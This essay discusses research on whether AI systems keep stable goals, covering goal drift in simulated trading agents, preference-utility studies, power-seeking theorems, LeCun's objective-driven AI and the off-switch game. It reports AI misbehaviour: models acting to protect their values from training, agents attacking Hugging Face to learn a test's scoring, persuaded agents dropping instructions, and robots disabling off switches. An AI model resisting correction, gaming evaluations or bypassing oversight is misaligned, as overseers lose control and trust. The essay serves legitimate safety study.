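Another contributor thought the question exposed a further mistake, that of picturing goals as separate, definite things. He expected learning systems to have a continuous spread of possible values that depends on the situation and changes as they meet new situations. *Is strong coherence anti natural* describes a similar theory, shard theory, in which training strengthens rules of thumb that led to reward. These "shards" of value have more influence in situations like those in which the system learned them. So a system might care about one thing while writing code and another while comforting someone, without a single utility function governing both.

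*Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023) argues that a fixed utility function would be unnatural for highly capable systems, and cites the values that evolution produced as evidence. A mixture of values needn't make an agent chaotic. An agent that cares about both dogs and diamonds can learn to make sensible plans that sacrifice neither, without using one utility function in every context.

The contributor also described how a mixture might grow. Suppose someone has learned not to steal, not to kill and to be nice, and must now choose a charity. Her old values give little guidance, so she considers classical utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total happiness. It helps her choose a charity, but it also has implications for stealing and killing, which her old values already cover. So the old values "negotiate" with the new one. She looks for cases where they conflict, and each time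 she changes the new value, limits where it applies or gives it up. She may end up with a version of utilitarianism that respects rules. The contributor thinks this is roughly what people do in moral philosophy, and that learning systems would tend to do it too.

This gives a system a reason to add to its values, which an agent with one complete utility function would not have. The finality argument isn't much of an obstacle, because the old values didn't cover charities, and the system accepts the new value only on terms compatible with the old ones.

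However, bargaining can also lead back to a single utility function. Imagine that an agent consists of two parts and makes a trade only if neither part objects. If one part cares more about eggs, the other cares more about albums, and both like money, the agent will have the gaps that Thornley describes. Suppose that half of the available trades give the first part 10 units of what it values and take 1 unit from the second, and the other half do the reverse. Each part will veto the trades that leave it worse off, so no trades happen and neither part gains anything. If they agree beforehand to accept every trade, each can expect to gain (10 − 1) / 2 = 4.5 units per trade. The agent then behaves as if it were maximising the sum of their two utilities.

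The contributor accepts this. He thinks sufficiently rational parts should agree on a joint policy that no part could improve on without making another worse off, and that the whole system would then act as though it had a utility function. So his dispute with the defenders of fixed goals is partly about timing and partly about what a merged goal would contain. Alice's merged goal could be very narrow if one side won, whereas a bargain between many values would keep something of each.

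### When one goal would win out

The pressure towards a single goal depends largely on how often an agent's values compete for the same thing. A system that prefers tidy code in one setting and polite conversation in another can keep both preferences indefinitely. One contributor to the 2022 discussion argued that training might even protect this arrangement by penalising any overall goal that interfered with habits that worked well in their own settings. If the values compete for the same money or computing time over many months, more is wasted, and the agent has more reason to weigh them on a common scale. Training on long projects that developers score only at the end would also encourage a common scale.

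Whether the agent can act on that reason also matters. To merge its values, it has to notice the conflict, work out an agreement and enforce it. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself could do all of this much more easily than a human can. If its hardware is spread out, or its parts work better separately, an internal market for resources might suit it better than a central goal. Outside pressure can also change an agent that has no inner conflict. An assistant that will trade fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays and ten on other days is coherent, in Grace's view, and has no reason of its own to change. But if its owner would never trade more than twelve, she has a reason to change it.

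The first very capable systems might have no single final goal, and later ones might acquire one. The contributor who thought that training could protect separate values considered these two claims consistent. Researchers would need to find out whether a single preference ranking predicts a system's choices in unfamiliar settings, and whether it predicts them better as systems become more capable. They would also have to test the same system repeatedly over time, because a system that appears coherent during a short test could change its preferences later.

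## What trained AI systems show about stable goals

Researchers can now test some of these questions on real systems. They have to ask how a trained system came to have a goal before they ask whether it keeps that goal, because training scores a system's behaviour without writing a goal into it.

### How training produces aims

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the robot more likely to act the same way in similar situations. Suppose the robot later works out that it could press the button itself and collect the reward without tidying anything. Turner sees no reason to expect it to do so, because its training has built up habits of noticing and moving rubbish and has never reinforced thoughts about the button. A robot that had come to care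 about tidy rooms would even have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would gradually train the robot to care about pressing buttons instead.

Turner accepts that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but points out that it selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with the reward. If a robot gets its reward only for reaching the only red object in the room, training equally favours robots that want the reward, robots that want that object and robots that want red things.

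Turner later added that the essay is about "model-free" methods, in which the system doesn't learn to predict the results of its actions. He had not analysed systems that start out as language models. He also conceded that training on very varied tasks might lead a system to care about reward itself, since reward may be all that solving mazes and writing sonnets have in common. The essay gives a good reason not to assume that today's models pursue their training score, but we can't tell from it what they do pursue.

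The problem with the red object had already appeared in a real, though very small, system. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which it has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent pursuing the coin would have earned the same score as one trying only to reach the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and often missed the coin.

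More varied training largely fixed this. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in it.

The reward function in CoinRun was correct, so designers can specify the right objective and still get a system that pursues a different one. The experiment provides little evidence about whether goals persist, since the agent had no way of changing its goal. It also provides no evidence about whether common sense would have helped, because the agent knew nothing about what its designers wanted.

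### Fitting a ranking to a model's answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the preferences of 23 language models by asking them to choose between pairs of possible outcomes, answering only A or B. The outcomes were described briefly and ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, the researchers asked about a selection, presenting the options in both orders.

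They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the choices. A model doesn't always answer the same way twice, so each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², which measures how much the utility wavers. The predicted probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)).

Φ turns a distance on a bell curve into a probability. It gives 0.5 for a distance of 0 and about 0.84 for a distance of 1. If a parrot has an average utility of 1 and a goldfish 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time. If each variance is 2, the figure falls to 69%.

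The larger the model, the better such a function predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three preferences were circular, like the pizza agent's. If a model chose at random between each pair, a quarter would be circular. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as an expected-utility maximiser would. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

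The basic result has held up in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports rankings for seven models in four areas: religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices the researchers set aside for testing.

This is evidence that the models' answers are ordered, but not that the models have one overriding goal, since a consistent ranking can contain many values. A ranking found in a system's answers need not control what the system does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also tests behaviour, and reports a gap between the fitted utilities and how the models act.

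### How the question changes the answer

A model that must answer A or B can't show that it has no preference between the two, a possibility that matters for the coherence arguments. Mazeika and colleagues took the greater decisiveness of larger models as a sign that their preferences are complete. But a model with many of the gaps that Thornley describes would still have to pick an answer.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested this on one of the most striking results in "Utility Engineering". Mazeika and colleagues had calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and her co-authors asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two scales. When the scale had four answers, each favouring one country or the other, GPT-4o seemed to value lives unequally. When the scale also had a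 middle answer, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

Defenders of the original result can say that the middle answer is merely polite. People with strong biases also say that all lives are equal, and Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny having such preferences when someone asks it directly. Thornley's test of adding a dollar might help, with a life in place of the dollar. If GPT-4o is indifferent between ten lives in one country and ten in another, it should prefer whichever side gains an eleventh. If it still answered "No preference", it might have a gap in its preferences or just a habit of giving that answer.

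Khan and colleagues also found instability when they gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the presentation, for example by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words. The models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between human answers from different countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). In another test, the models compared job applicants' cover letters, and asking for reasons before the ratings could change the ratings substantially. Survey designers know that such changes affect people too, but a single questionnaire is still not a reliable measure of a model's values.

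Wording can have an even larger effect. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of 82 models on a voting problem in which an individual's interest conflicted with the group's. Each model answered two logically equivalent versions of the problem 20 times each. The models chose a given option in 4.3% of answers to one version and 68.8% of answers to the other.

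These findings conflict less than they appear to. Mazeika and colleagues used one standard question and averaged over the order of the options, which cancelled out some of the effects of presentation. The remaining pattern may be a genuine tendency that predicts further answers to the same kind of question very well. But predicting what a model would do in an unfamiliar situation requires a ranking that holds when the question changes, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

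### Keeping an assigned goal through a long task

Goal drift is the gradual departure of an AI agent's behaviour from the goal it was given, so answers to short questions can't reveal it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, looked for it by putting four language models in charge of an imaginary investment fund. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, set the agent's goal as either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step of the simulation represented three months. The agent then received news stories, and emails from clients and staff, containing arguments for the other goal but no orders to switch to it.

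The drift score compares the agent's behavior under pressure with its behavior in a run without pressure. If it puts 80% of its available money into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

When the models were simply told to maximise profits, their final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. The two usually considered more capable, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest. When the goal was to cut emissions, the scores were between 0.25 and 0.37. All four models drifted much less when the prompt also stated bluntly that the assigned goal was their only one.

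In a harder test, the agent first had to pursue profit as a means to cutting emissions later. This tested whether it would come to treat the means as an end, much as the key-collecting agent had. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some of which involved more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of trading before the switch to cutting emissions. When agents failed, they more often kept old stocks they should have sold than bought new ones they should have avoided.

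To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's trading history with a filler message of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction did not seem to explain it. When they filled the history with nonsense replies instead, agents tended to drift more as the number of replies grew. The researchers conclude that agents drift largely by copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, though they call this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If they are right, drift is very unlike the change of goal that Totschnig expects, since the agent doesn't reflect on its goal and find it inadequate.

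About a year later the same pressure hardly worked any more. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, put newer models through 30 steps of the trading simulation and found almost no drift in any of them. They then let each model take over from GPT-4o mini after it had already drifted, so that the new model inherited a record of somebody else's bad decisions. In another test they let a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal. Here is how some of the models did:

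| Model | After taking over a record of drift | After the goal in the prompt changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Followed the assigned goal | Switched to the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning before it acts | Usually identified the assigned goal but pursued it poorly | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning before it acts | Usually identified the assigned goal but pursued it poorly | Usually switched |
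| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | Copied the drift | Switched |
| Qwen3-235B | Copied the drift | Kept the old goal |

Qwen3-235B's results show how easily a test of persistence can mislead. The model failed to adopt the new goal (last column), but it also gave up its assigned goal to follow another model's record. A tendency to continue whatever the record contains would explain both results without any lasting goal, so the last column alone does not establish that the model guards its goal against its operators. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning also consistently failed to adopt the new goal. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether such models had missed the change in the prompt or deliberately ignored it.

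Resistance to drift also did not come from a general tendency to follow the operator's instructions. When a user's message openly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini always followed the system prompt. Qwen3-235B did so next most often, ahead of models that had resisted drift better.

"Drift" also covers several different failures. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes commitment drift, in which the goal drops out of the agent's working material, from binding drift, in which the goal is still there but the agent loses track of which object it concerns. An assistant asked to delete an old copy of a file might forget the task, or it might remember the task but delete the new copy. Only the first failure resembles a loss of purpose, but a single score would not distinguish them. Failures can also be sudden. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research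 on long tasks, describes a simulated vending-machine business in which capable models made a profit in most runs. Yet every model sometimes fell into a destructive loop, from which it rarely recovered.

A departure from the goal is not always clearly a failure. Menon and colleagues also ran a simulated emergency room in which the assigned goal was to treat insured patients first, while news of deaths and messages from the administration pushed the agent to treat the sickest first. An agent that did so would score as drifting, though many people would think better of it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that researchers still have not agreed on a criterion for telling drift from acceptable adaptation. Without one, a high score for persistence could mean either that a system is reliable or that it fails to adapt when it should.

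### Values that come from training

In all these drift experiments, the agent got its goal from a prompt. The worry about misspecified objectives is more about goals that a system learns in training, which an operator can't change by editing a prompt. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looks for goals inside a network, but the goals it studies are short programming tasks spelled out in the prompt. The paper tests only whether the network retains the goal while writing the answer, not whether the network would pursue it despite obstacles.

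Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rate futures in which the models' preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models tended to give lower ratings to reversals of stronger preferences. This is how Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would judge a change to its utility function. But the models were comparing sentences about a hypothetical future, and their training data must include many stories of people who dread being brainwashed. Mazeika and colleagues say the result doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

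Arike and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which language models sometimes acted to protect their existing values from training, although nobody had instructed them to. This supports persistence more directly than any questionnaire can, because the models acted on their present values when facing a change to them. They did so only sometimes, which fits a tendency better than the strict rule that the finality argument describes.

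### Consistent errors and random ones

A system that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction again and again. If it has no stable goal, its mistakes should be more scattered. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to ask what kind of failure to expect from more capable systems. They divide a model's error into bias, which is how far its average result lies from the correct one, and variance, which is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next:

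error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if all its error is random.

Suppose three programming assistants attempt the same task many times, and ten automatic tests check each attempt. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the error on a test is the average squared distance from 1. These are the averages over the ten tests:

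| Assistant | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same two tests | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Passes each test in 80% of attempts | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Passes each test in 95% of attempts | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

For the second assistant, the average result on each test is 0.8, so the squared bias is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The first two assistants fail equally often, but only the first fails in a way that someone could mistake for a purpose. The third has less bias and less variance than the second, yet its error-incoherence is higher because its bias has shrunk by a larger proportion.

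Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually sampled at least 30 answers per question. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning. Harder questions need more reasoning, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were markedly more incoherent but about equally accurate.

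The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

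*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) disputes the trend with size. It reports that when a model gives a single answer on each attempt, the formula for multiple-choice questions treats the model's typical answer as almost entirely its most common one. If that answer is correct, the bias vanishes and the formula counts every mistake as random. A model that answers a question incorrectly once in a hundred attempts therefore scores close to 1 for incoherence, as does a model that answers incorrectly forty times. As larger models get more questions mostly right, this alone could make them look less coherent. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, four other measures of incoherence fell from the smallest model to the largest in all three families tested, while the original measure rose in two of them.

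The criticism is less of a problem for the finding about long reasoning, because the longer and shorter attempts at each question were about equally accurate. So it is reasonable to believe that current models become more erratic over a long chain of thought or action, but it is too early to say that more capable models are more erratic in general.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If this held generally, it would weaken the worry about misspecified objectives. But they believe that their tasks had no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted, and the worry is about cases where there is one. In those cases, part of the bias comes from the training objective itself. A more capable model would come closer to that objective and make fewer other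 errors, so the designers' mistake would account for a growing share of the errors that remained.

A model can also have high bias without having a wrong goal. For example, a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has high bias, but it may just have learned some incorrect chemistry.

### Understanding people and acting on it

Pinker and Loosemore expected a capable machine to do what people meant. Present models often understand what people mean, so developers can observe how far that understanding guides their behaviour. In Menon and colleagues' experiments, several models recognised the assigned goal but failed to follow it. Some correctly put each new budget into profitable stocks but kept the environmental stocks they should have sold. This looks more like incompetence than what a critic might call knowing without caring, because there is no sign that these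 models were pursuing a different goal.

Human values seem to influence how models behave. Arike and colleagues found that messages were most effective at causing goal drift when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, for example by arguing that higher profits would help pension funds. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models generally gave lower utilities to outcomes in which an AI gained power by force, though some capable models were exceptions. Both results give some support to Heylighen and Mitchell's view that a system acquires values along with intelligence, at least when its intelligence comes from human writing. The pension-fund messages also show that an outsider can use those values to persuade a system to abandon its instructions.

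But in August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face mainly to learn how a test was scoring them, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. This is strong evidence against Heylighen's expectation that habits learned from human writing would keep language models away from harmful steps. It also suggests that interest in the score can influence a system's behaviour more than Turner's robot example implies, although a system might try to learn how a test works only to pass it. The incident shows that habits learned from human writing don't reliably prevent such behaviour, though a single case can't show how common it is.

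### From present models to far more capable ones

The drift experiments show how quickly such findings can go out of date. In 2025, all four models that Arike and colleagues tested drifted, but within about a year most newer models withstood the same pressure. Arike and colleagues had warned that their simulation was too simple to test frontier models and advised against using it to compare future ones. Menon and colleagues had to invent a new kind of pressure to find weaknesses, and GPT-5.1 withstood almost all of that too.

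The finality argument concerns an agent that can inspect or rewrite its own network, and none of the agents in these experiments could do either. A trading agent that drifts from its goal after 16 steps is not evidence against the argument, just as a person who forgets an errand doesn't refute the claim that people protect their deepest commitments. A trading agent that keeps to its instructions doesn't support the argument either, since it may never have evaluated an alternative.

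More capable systems might also answer questionnaires about their values strategically, as the brain-chemistry machine would behave well during tests. If they did, stable, agreeable answers would be harder to interpret than the erratic answers of current models.

Random error may be the least durable of these findings, because there are known ways to reduce it. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same. If the second programming assistant could average four attempts, its variance would drop from 0.16 to 0.04, and its error-incoherence from 0.80 to 0.50. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world usually can't undo a step and try again, so averaging won't always be possible. But an agent that learned to notice and correct its own slips would get some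 of the same benefit, and a larger share of its remaining errors would be consistent.

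## Whether the worry about wrong objectives depends on the goal being fixed

Tests on today's systems can't establish whether a far more capable machine would keep one goal for ever. But the worry about misspecified objectives may not require it to. In its simplest form, the argument makes four claims:

- People build a system that could do enormous harm.
- At some time, the system pursues something that would cause such harm.
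- It continues for long enough to do the damage.
- People can't correct it before then.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a fuller version. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) lists his premises before criticising the support for them. Carlsmith holds that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that people will have strong incentives to do so. He also holds that agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than agents with wrong goals that still look attractive to use. On his account, some of the agents with wrong goals will seek power over people, this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all control, and that loss will be a catastrophe. Carlsmith does not include a premise that an agent keeps its goal permanently. The four-step version also leaves out power-seeking, since a machine could do great harm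 without it.

| Claim | How long the goal has to last |
|---|---|
| The system could do enormous harm | No particular time |
| It pursues something harmful | Only a moment |
| It does the damage | As long as the plan takes |
| People can't correct it in time | No particular time if the damage is quick or hidden, but as long as the struggle lasts if the system resists |
| It goes on to turn everything within reach into paperclips | Indefinitely |
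| A machine with a good goal will always behave well | Indefinitely |

Only the last two claims require a permanent goal, and the four-step argument uses neither of them.

### What changing goals would do to the risk

A changing goal could still make a disaster less likely. Suppose a harmful plan takes six months, and each month there is a 10% chance that the machine's goal changes to something harmless. The machine then has a 0.9^6, or about 53%, chance of finishing the plan. If the plan takes five years, the chance falls to about 0.2%. Unstable goals therefore protect much better against slow disasters than against fast ones.

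Changes of goal could also make a disaster more likely, because each one is another chance to acquire a harmful goal, and a later good goal can't undo irreversible harm. If a machine took up a new goal at random each month, and one goal in a hundred led to irreversible harm within the month, the chance of at least one such month over ten years would be 1 − 0.99^120, or about 70%. A machine that picked once from the same goals and kept its choice would have a 1% chance of causing that harm.

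*Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, a 2022 LessWrong question, says the answer matters because a machine with a fixed goal would be an "inevitable world-ending nightmare", whereas a machine more like a person might have moral doubts and listen to arguments. The writer still expected that with the second kind of machine "we're not the dominant species anymore", which would be bad enough. Openness to argument also has its dangers, as when outsiders sent messages to the trading agents and talked them out of their instructions.

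One reply on LessWrong was that a mind whose aims kept shifting would still seek resources, influence, and most other things that are useful for nearly any aim. Savings are similarly useful to people who change careers every few years.

How far this applies to a machine depends on how it values its own future. Suppose it can spend a week pursuing its present aim to get 20 units of what it now values, or spend the week gathering resources that will produce 100 units of whatever it values next week. If it judges by its present aim, and that aim has a probability q of surviving the week, gathering is worth 100q units, so it should gather if q is above 0.2. A machine whose aims changed every hour would have little reason to gather resources, although training might still have given it the habit.

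The same reply pointed out that actions with large consequences have to "add up". A machine that spent Monday building a factory and Tuesday dismantling it would achieve very little. So unless a single act is enough to do the damage, a dangerous machine needs a somewhat stable goal, but only until the damage is done.

A later reviewer thought the pull towards a fixed overall goal would be "absolutely tiny" compared with the pull towards goals that people specify. The reviewer argued that what an AI system learns has always depended heavily on its training data, so we shouldn't trust predictions of its goals that leave out the data. This is a good reason to doubt that machines will drift towards strange goals of their own, but it is less reassuring about the goals that people specify, which may be wrong.

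### From useful to likely

Thorstad's point about robbing banks, that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful, applies whether or not goals are fixed. An argument for catastrophe has to show that a machine would care so little about the consequences that it would permanently disempower humanity to gain more power. Several researchers have tried to support this claim with theorems, but Thorstad argues that two of the best-known theorems are not enough to establish it.

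Alex Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in a certain sense, the best strategy under most reward functions is to keep options open, and being switched off closes them. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can reach three final states if it stays on and one if it shuts down. There are 24 ways to distribute the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 among these four states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6 of them.

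Thorstad replies by imagining Dreamland, a place that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it can do only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland replaces the shutdown state and contains 97 of the 100 final states, the best final state will be in Dreamland 97% of the time. By the same counting, most agents would choose to go there. A defender could say that an intelligent agent would see that all the dreams are much alike, but then the defender can no longer predict what the agent will do by counting states, which the argument about shutdown relied on. If the defender instead accepts that agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless.

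Counting also ignores that designers choose rewards for a reason. Thorstad imagines an agent that can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most of these acts are immoral, but that doesn't make an agent with even moderate moral motivation likely to commit one.

The other theorem comes from a 2015 paper by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, who divide a toy universe into regions made of bits. A superintelligent agent gives each region a weight and can use up a bit in one region to switch on a bit in another. If the region where people live has a weight of 1 and another has a weight of 3, each transfer from the first to the second gains 3 and loses 1, so the agent strips the human region. Thorstad finds this unsurprising and compares it to grinding coffee beans every morning, which he does because he cares little for the beans. He adds that designers could give the human region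 a large weight, and the agent would then move resources towards people.

This answer seems too quick. In the toy universe, a large weight on the human region makes the agent switch on as many bits there as possible, whether or not the people there want them on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that people's preferences would probably go unsatisfied in either case. Thorstad is right that their theorems don't establish this, because it rests on a separate claim that human preferences are complicated and unlike the machine's. But that claim is central to the worry about misspecified objectives, and designers can't avoid the problem by giving people more weight in the objective.

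Thorstad has shown that the theorems give little support to the claim that a wide range of agents would seek catastrophic amounts of power. The four-step argument requires only one such agent, or one that does the harm some other way, so its second claim is easier to satisfy. But someone still has to show how likely that claim is to be true, and the usefulness of power isn't enough to show this.

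### Totschnig's good news and bad news

Totschnig argues that a general intelligence may revise its goal as its understanding grows. He concludes that we needn't fear a paperclip maximiser or anything like it, which he calls good news. The bad news, he says, is that we can't expect to control a superhuman machine as if it were a genie in a bottle.

Totschnig points out that the fear and the hope about superintelligence both assume that a machine will never change its final goal. On that assumption, a foolish goal will lead to relentless destruction, but a goal of serving humanity will make the machine serve us loyally for as long as it exists. Many people who fear the paperclip maximiser therefore urge researchers to put all their effort into finding the right goal. If Totschnig is correct, that effort can't secure good behaviour, because the machine will eventually decide for itself what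 to pursue. He asks how confident we could be that it would choose to respect human beings.

His argument doesn't fully support his good news, because the goal could change too late. He rules out a machine that makes paperclips forever, but the four-step argument doesn't depend on such a machine. His bad news is better supported, although choosing a good goal could still give people time to prepare. If a good goal had a 1% chance of changing each month, it would have about a 30% chance of lasting ten years.

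### Fixed objectives as a safeguard

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he proposed this, wants machines to have fixed objectives because he thinks this will make them safe. In August 2025, Crest Africa reported his proposal to hardwire AI systems so that they can only work towards the objectives people set. They would also have to stay within guardrails, such as a rule against running people over. LeCun compared these built-in objectives to the instincts and drives of animals. He calls the approach "objective-driven AI", and his *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) describes the aim as systems that can learn, reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe".

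Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a design in which a world model predicts what might happen and a cost module turns each prediction into one number that represents the agent's discomfort. Part of the cost module, the intrinsic cost, is "hard-wired and immutable (not trainable)". It measures immediate discomfort, including the discomfort of breaking a built-in rule. Another part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The agent tries to minimize intrinsic cost over the long run.

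Suppose a delivery robot picks the route with the lowest score, where the score is the number of minutes the route will take plus 1,000 times the probability of hitting someone. A five-minute route with a 1% chance of a collision scores 5 + 10 = 15. An eight-minute route with a 0.1% chance scores 8 + 1 = 9, so the robot takes the longer route. Now suppose its world model doesn't classify a child in a dinosaur costume as a person, and so puts the chance of a collision on the short route at 0.1% as well. The short route then scores only 6, so the robot takes it, and the guardrail no longer protects the child even though it hasn't changed.

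LeCun's design therefore fixes the rule but not everything that determines how the robot follows it. The critic is also learned, so it could pick up a poor substitute for the intrinsic cost, just as the key-collecting agent learned to collect keys rather than open chests. The hardwired intrinsic cost still has to be right, too. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* notes that LeCun calls for cost terms to serve as safety guardrails but doesn't specify what they are. If an engineer leaves something out, further training won't add it, because training can't change the intrinsic cost.

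The proposal has an advantage over current practice. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in which LeCun contrasts systems that are "controllable and safe by design" with large language models, which developers try to make safe by fine-tuning. A designer can at least read a hardwired rule and know that training hasn't altered it. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun compares the task to making aeroplanes safe through careful engineering and regulation. This comparison, like Pinker's falling accident rates, applies only while people can correct the machine. A fixed objective makes errors easier to find and repair during that time, but afterwards it preserves any error they missed.

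### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell proposes leaving the content of a machine's objective open. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives three principles for this design. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

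*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2016) analyses a simple game between a robot and a human to see why uncertainty might make a machine accept correction. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch, it can switch itself off, or it can tell the human its plan and let her either allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but doesn't know how good the action would be for her.

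Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to her and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20. Its options are worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2;
- switching itself off: 0;
- letting an informed human decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best by asking, because the human will allow the action if it is good and prevent it if it is bad. The off switch is now useful to the robot because it can prevent the −20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses what is best for her, the robot never loses by leaving the decision to her. It gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

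The gain comes from what the human knows. If she pressed the switch at random and allowed the action 60% of the time, asking would be worth 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, which is worse than switching off. Uncertainty also wouldn't help a robot that could never learn more about her preferences, because it could replace its two possibilities with their average of −2 and behave as if it were certain.

A robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing by asking a human before it acts. If it is sure an action is worth +10, it expects 10 from acting at once and 10 from asking a perfectly rational human, because it is sure she will agree. If it thinks she has a 5% chance of wrongly switching it off, it expects only 9.5 from asking, so it will disable the switch. It would do the same if the action were really worth −20, because it acts on its belief that the value is +10. Russell sees this danger in a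 machine with a fixed, fully specified objective.

### When the robot stops asking

People make mistakes, and a robot should sometimes ignore their instructions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that estimates the human's preferences from what she communicates. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables its off switch. If she is fallible, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences, and even then it may disable it.

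The robot also has less reason to ask as it learns. The table shows this as the robot becomes more confident that the action is worth +10 rather than −20. The last column assumes that the human is equally likely to make a mistake whether the action is good or bad.

| Probability of +10 | Value of acting at once | Value of asking an informed human | Gain over the next best option | Error rate above which asking doesn't pay |
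|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 | About 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

In the first row, a robot that expected too many mistakes would switch itself off, which is safe. In the other rows, it would go ahead without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, more realistically, that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but the problem remains. Suppose a woman lets through only 2% of the actions worth −20 but blocks 12% of those worth +10. If the robot gives an action a 0.95 probability of being worth +10 and otherwise expects −20, asking her is worth about 8.3, while acting at once is worth 8.5. The robot will therefore bypass her, even though she rarely lets a harmful action through.

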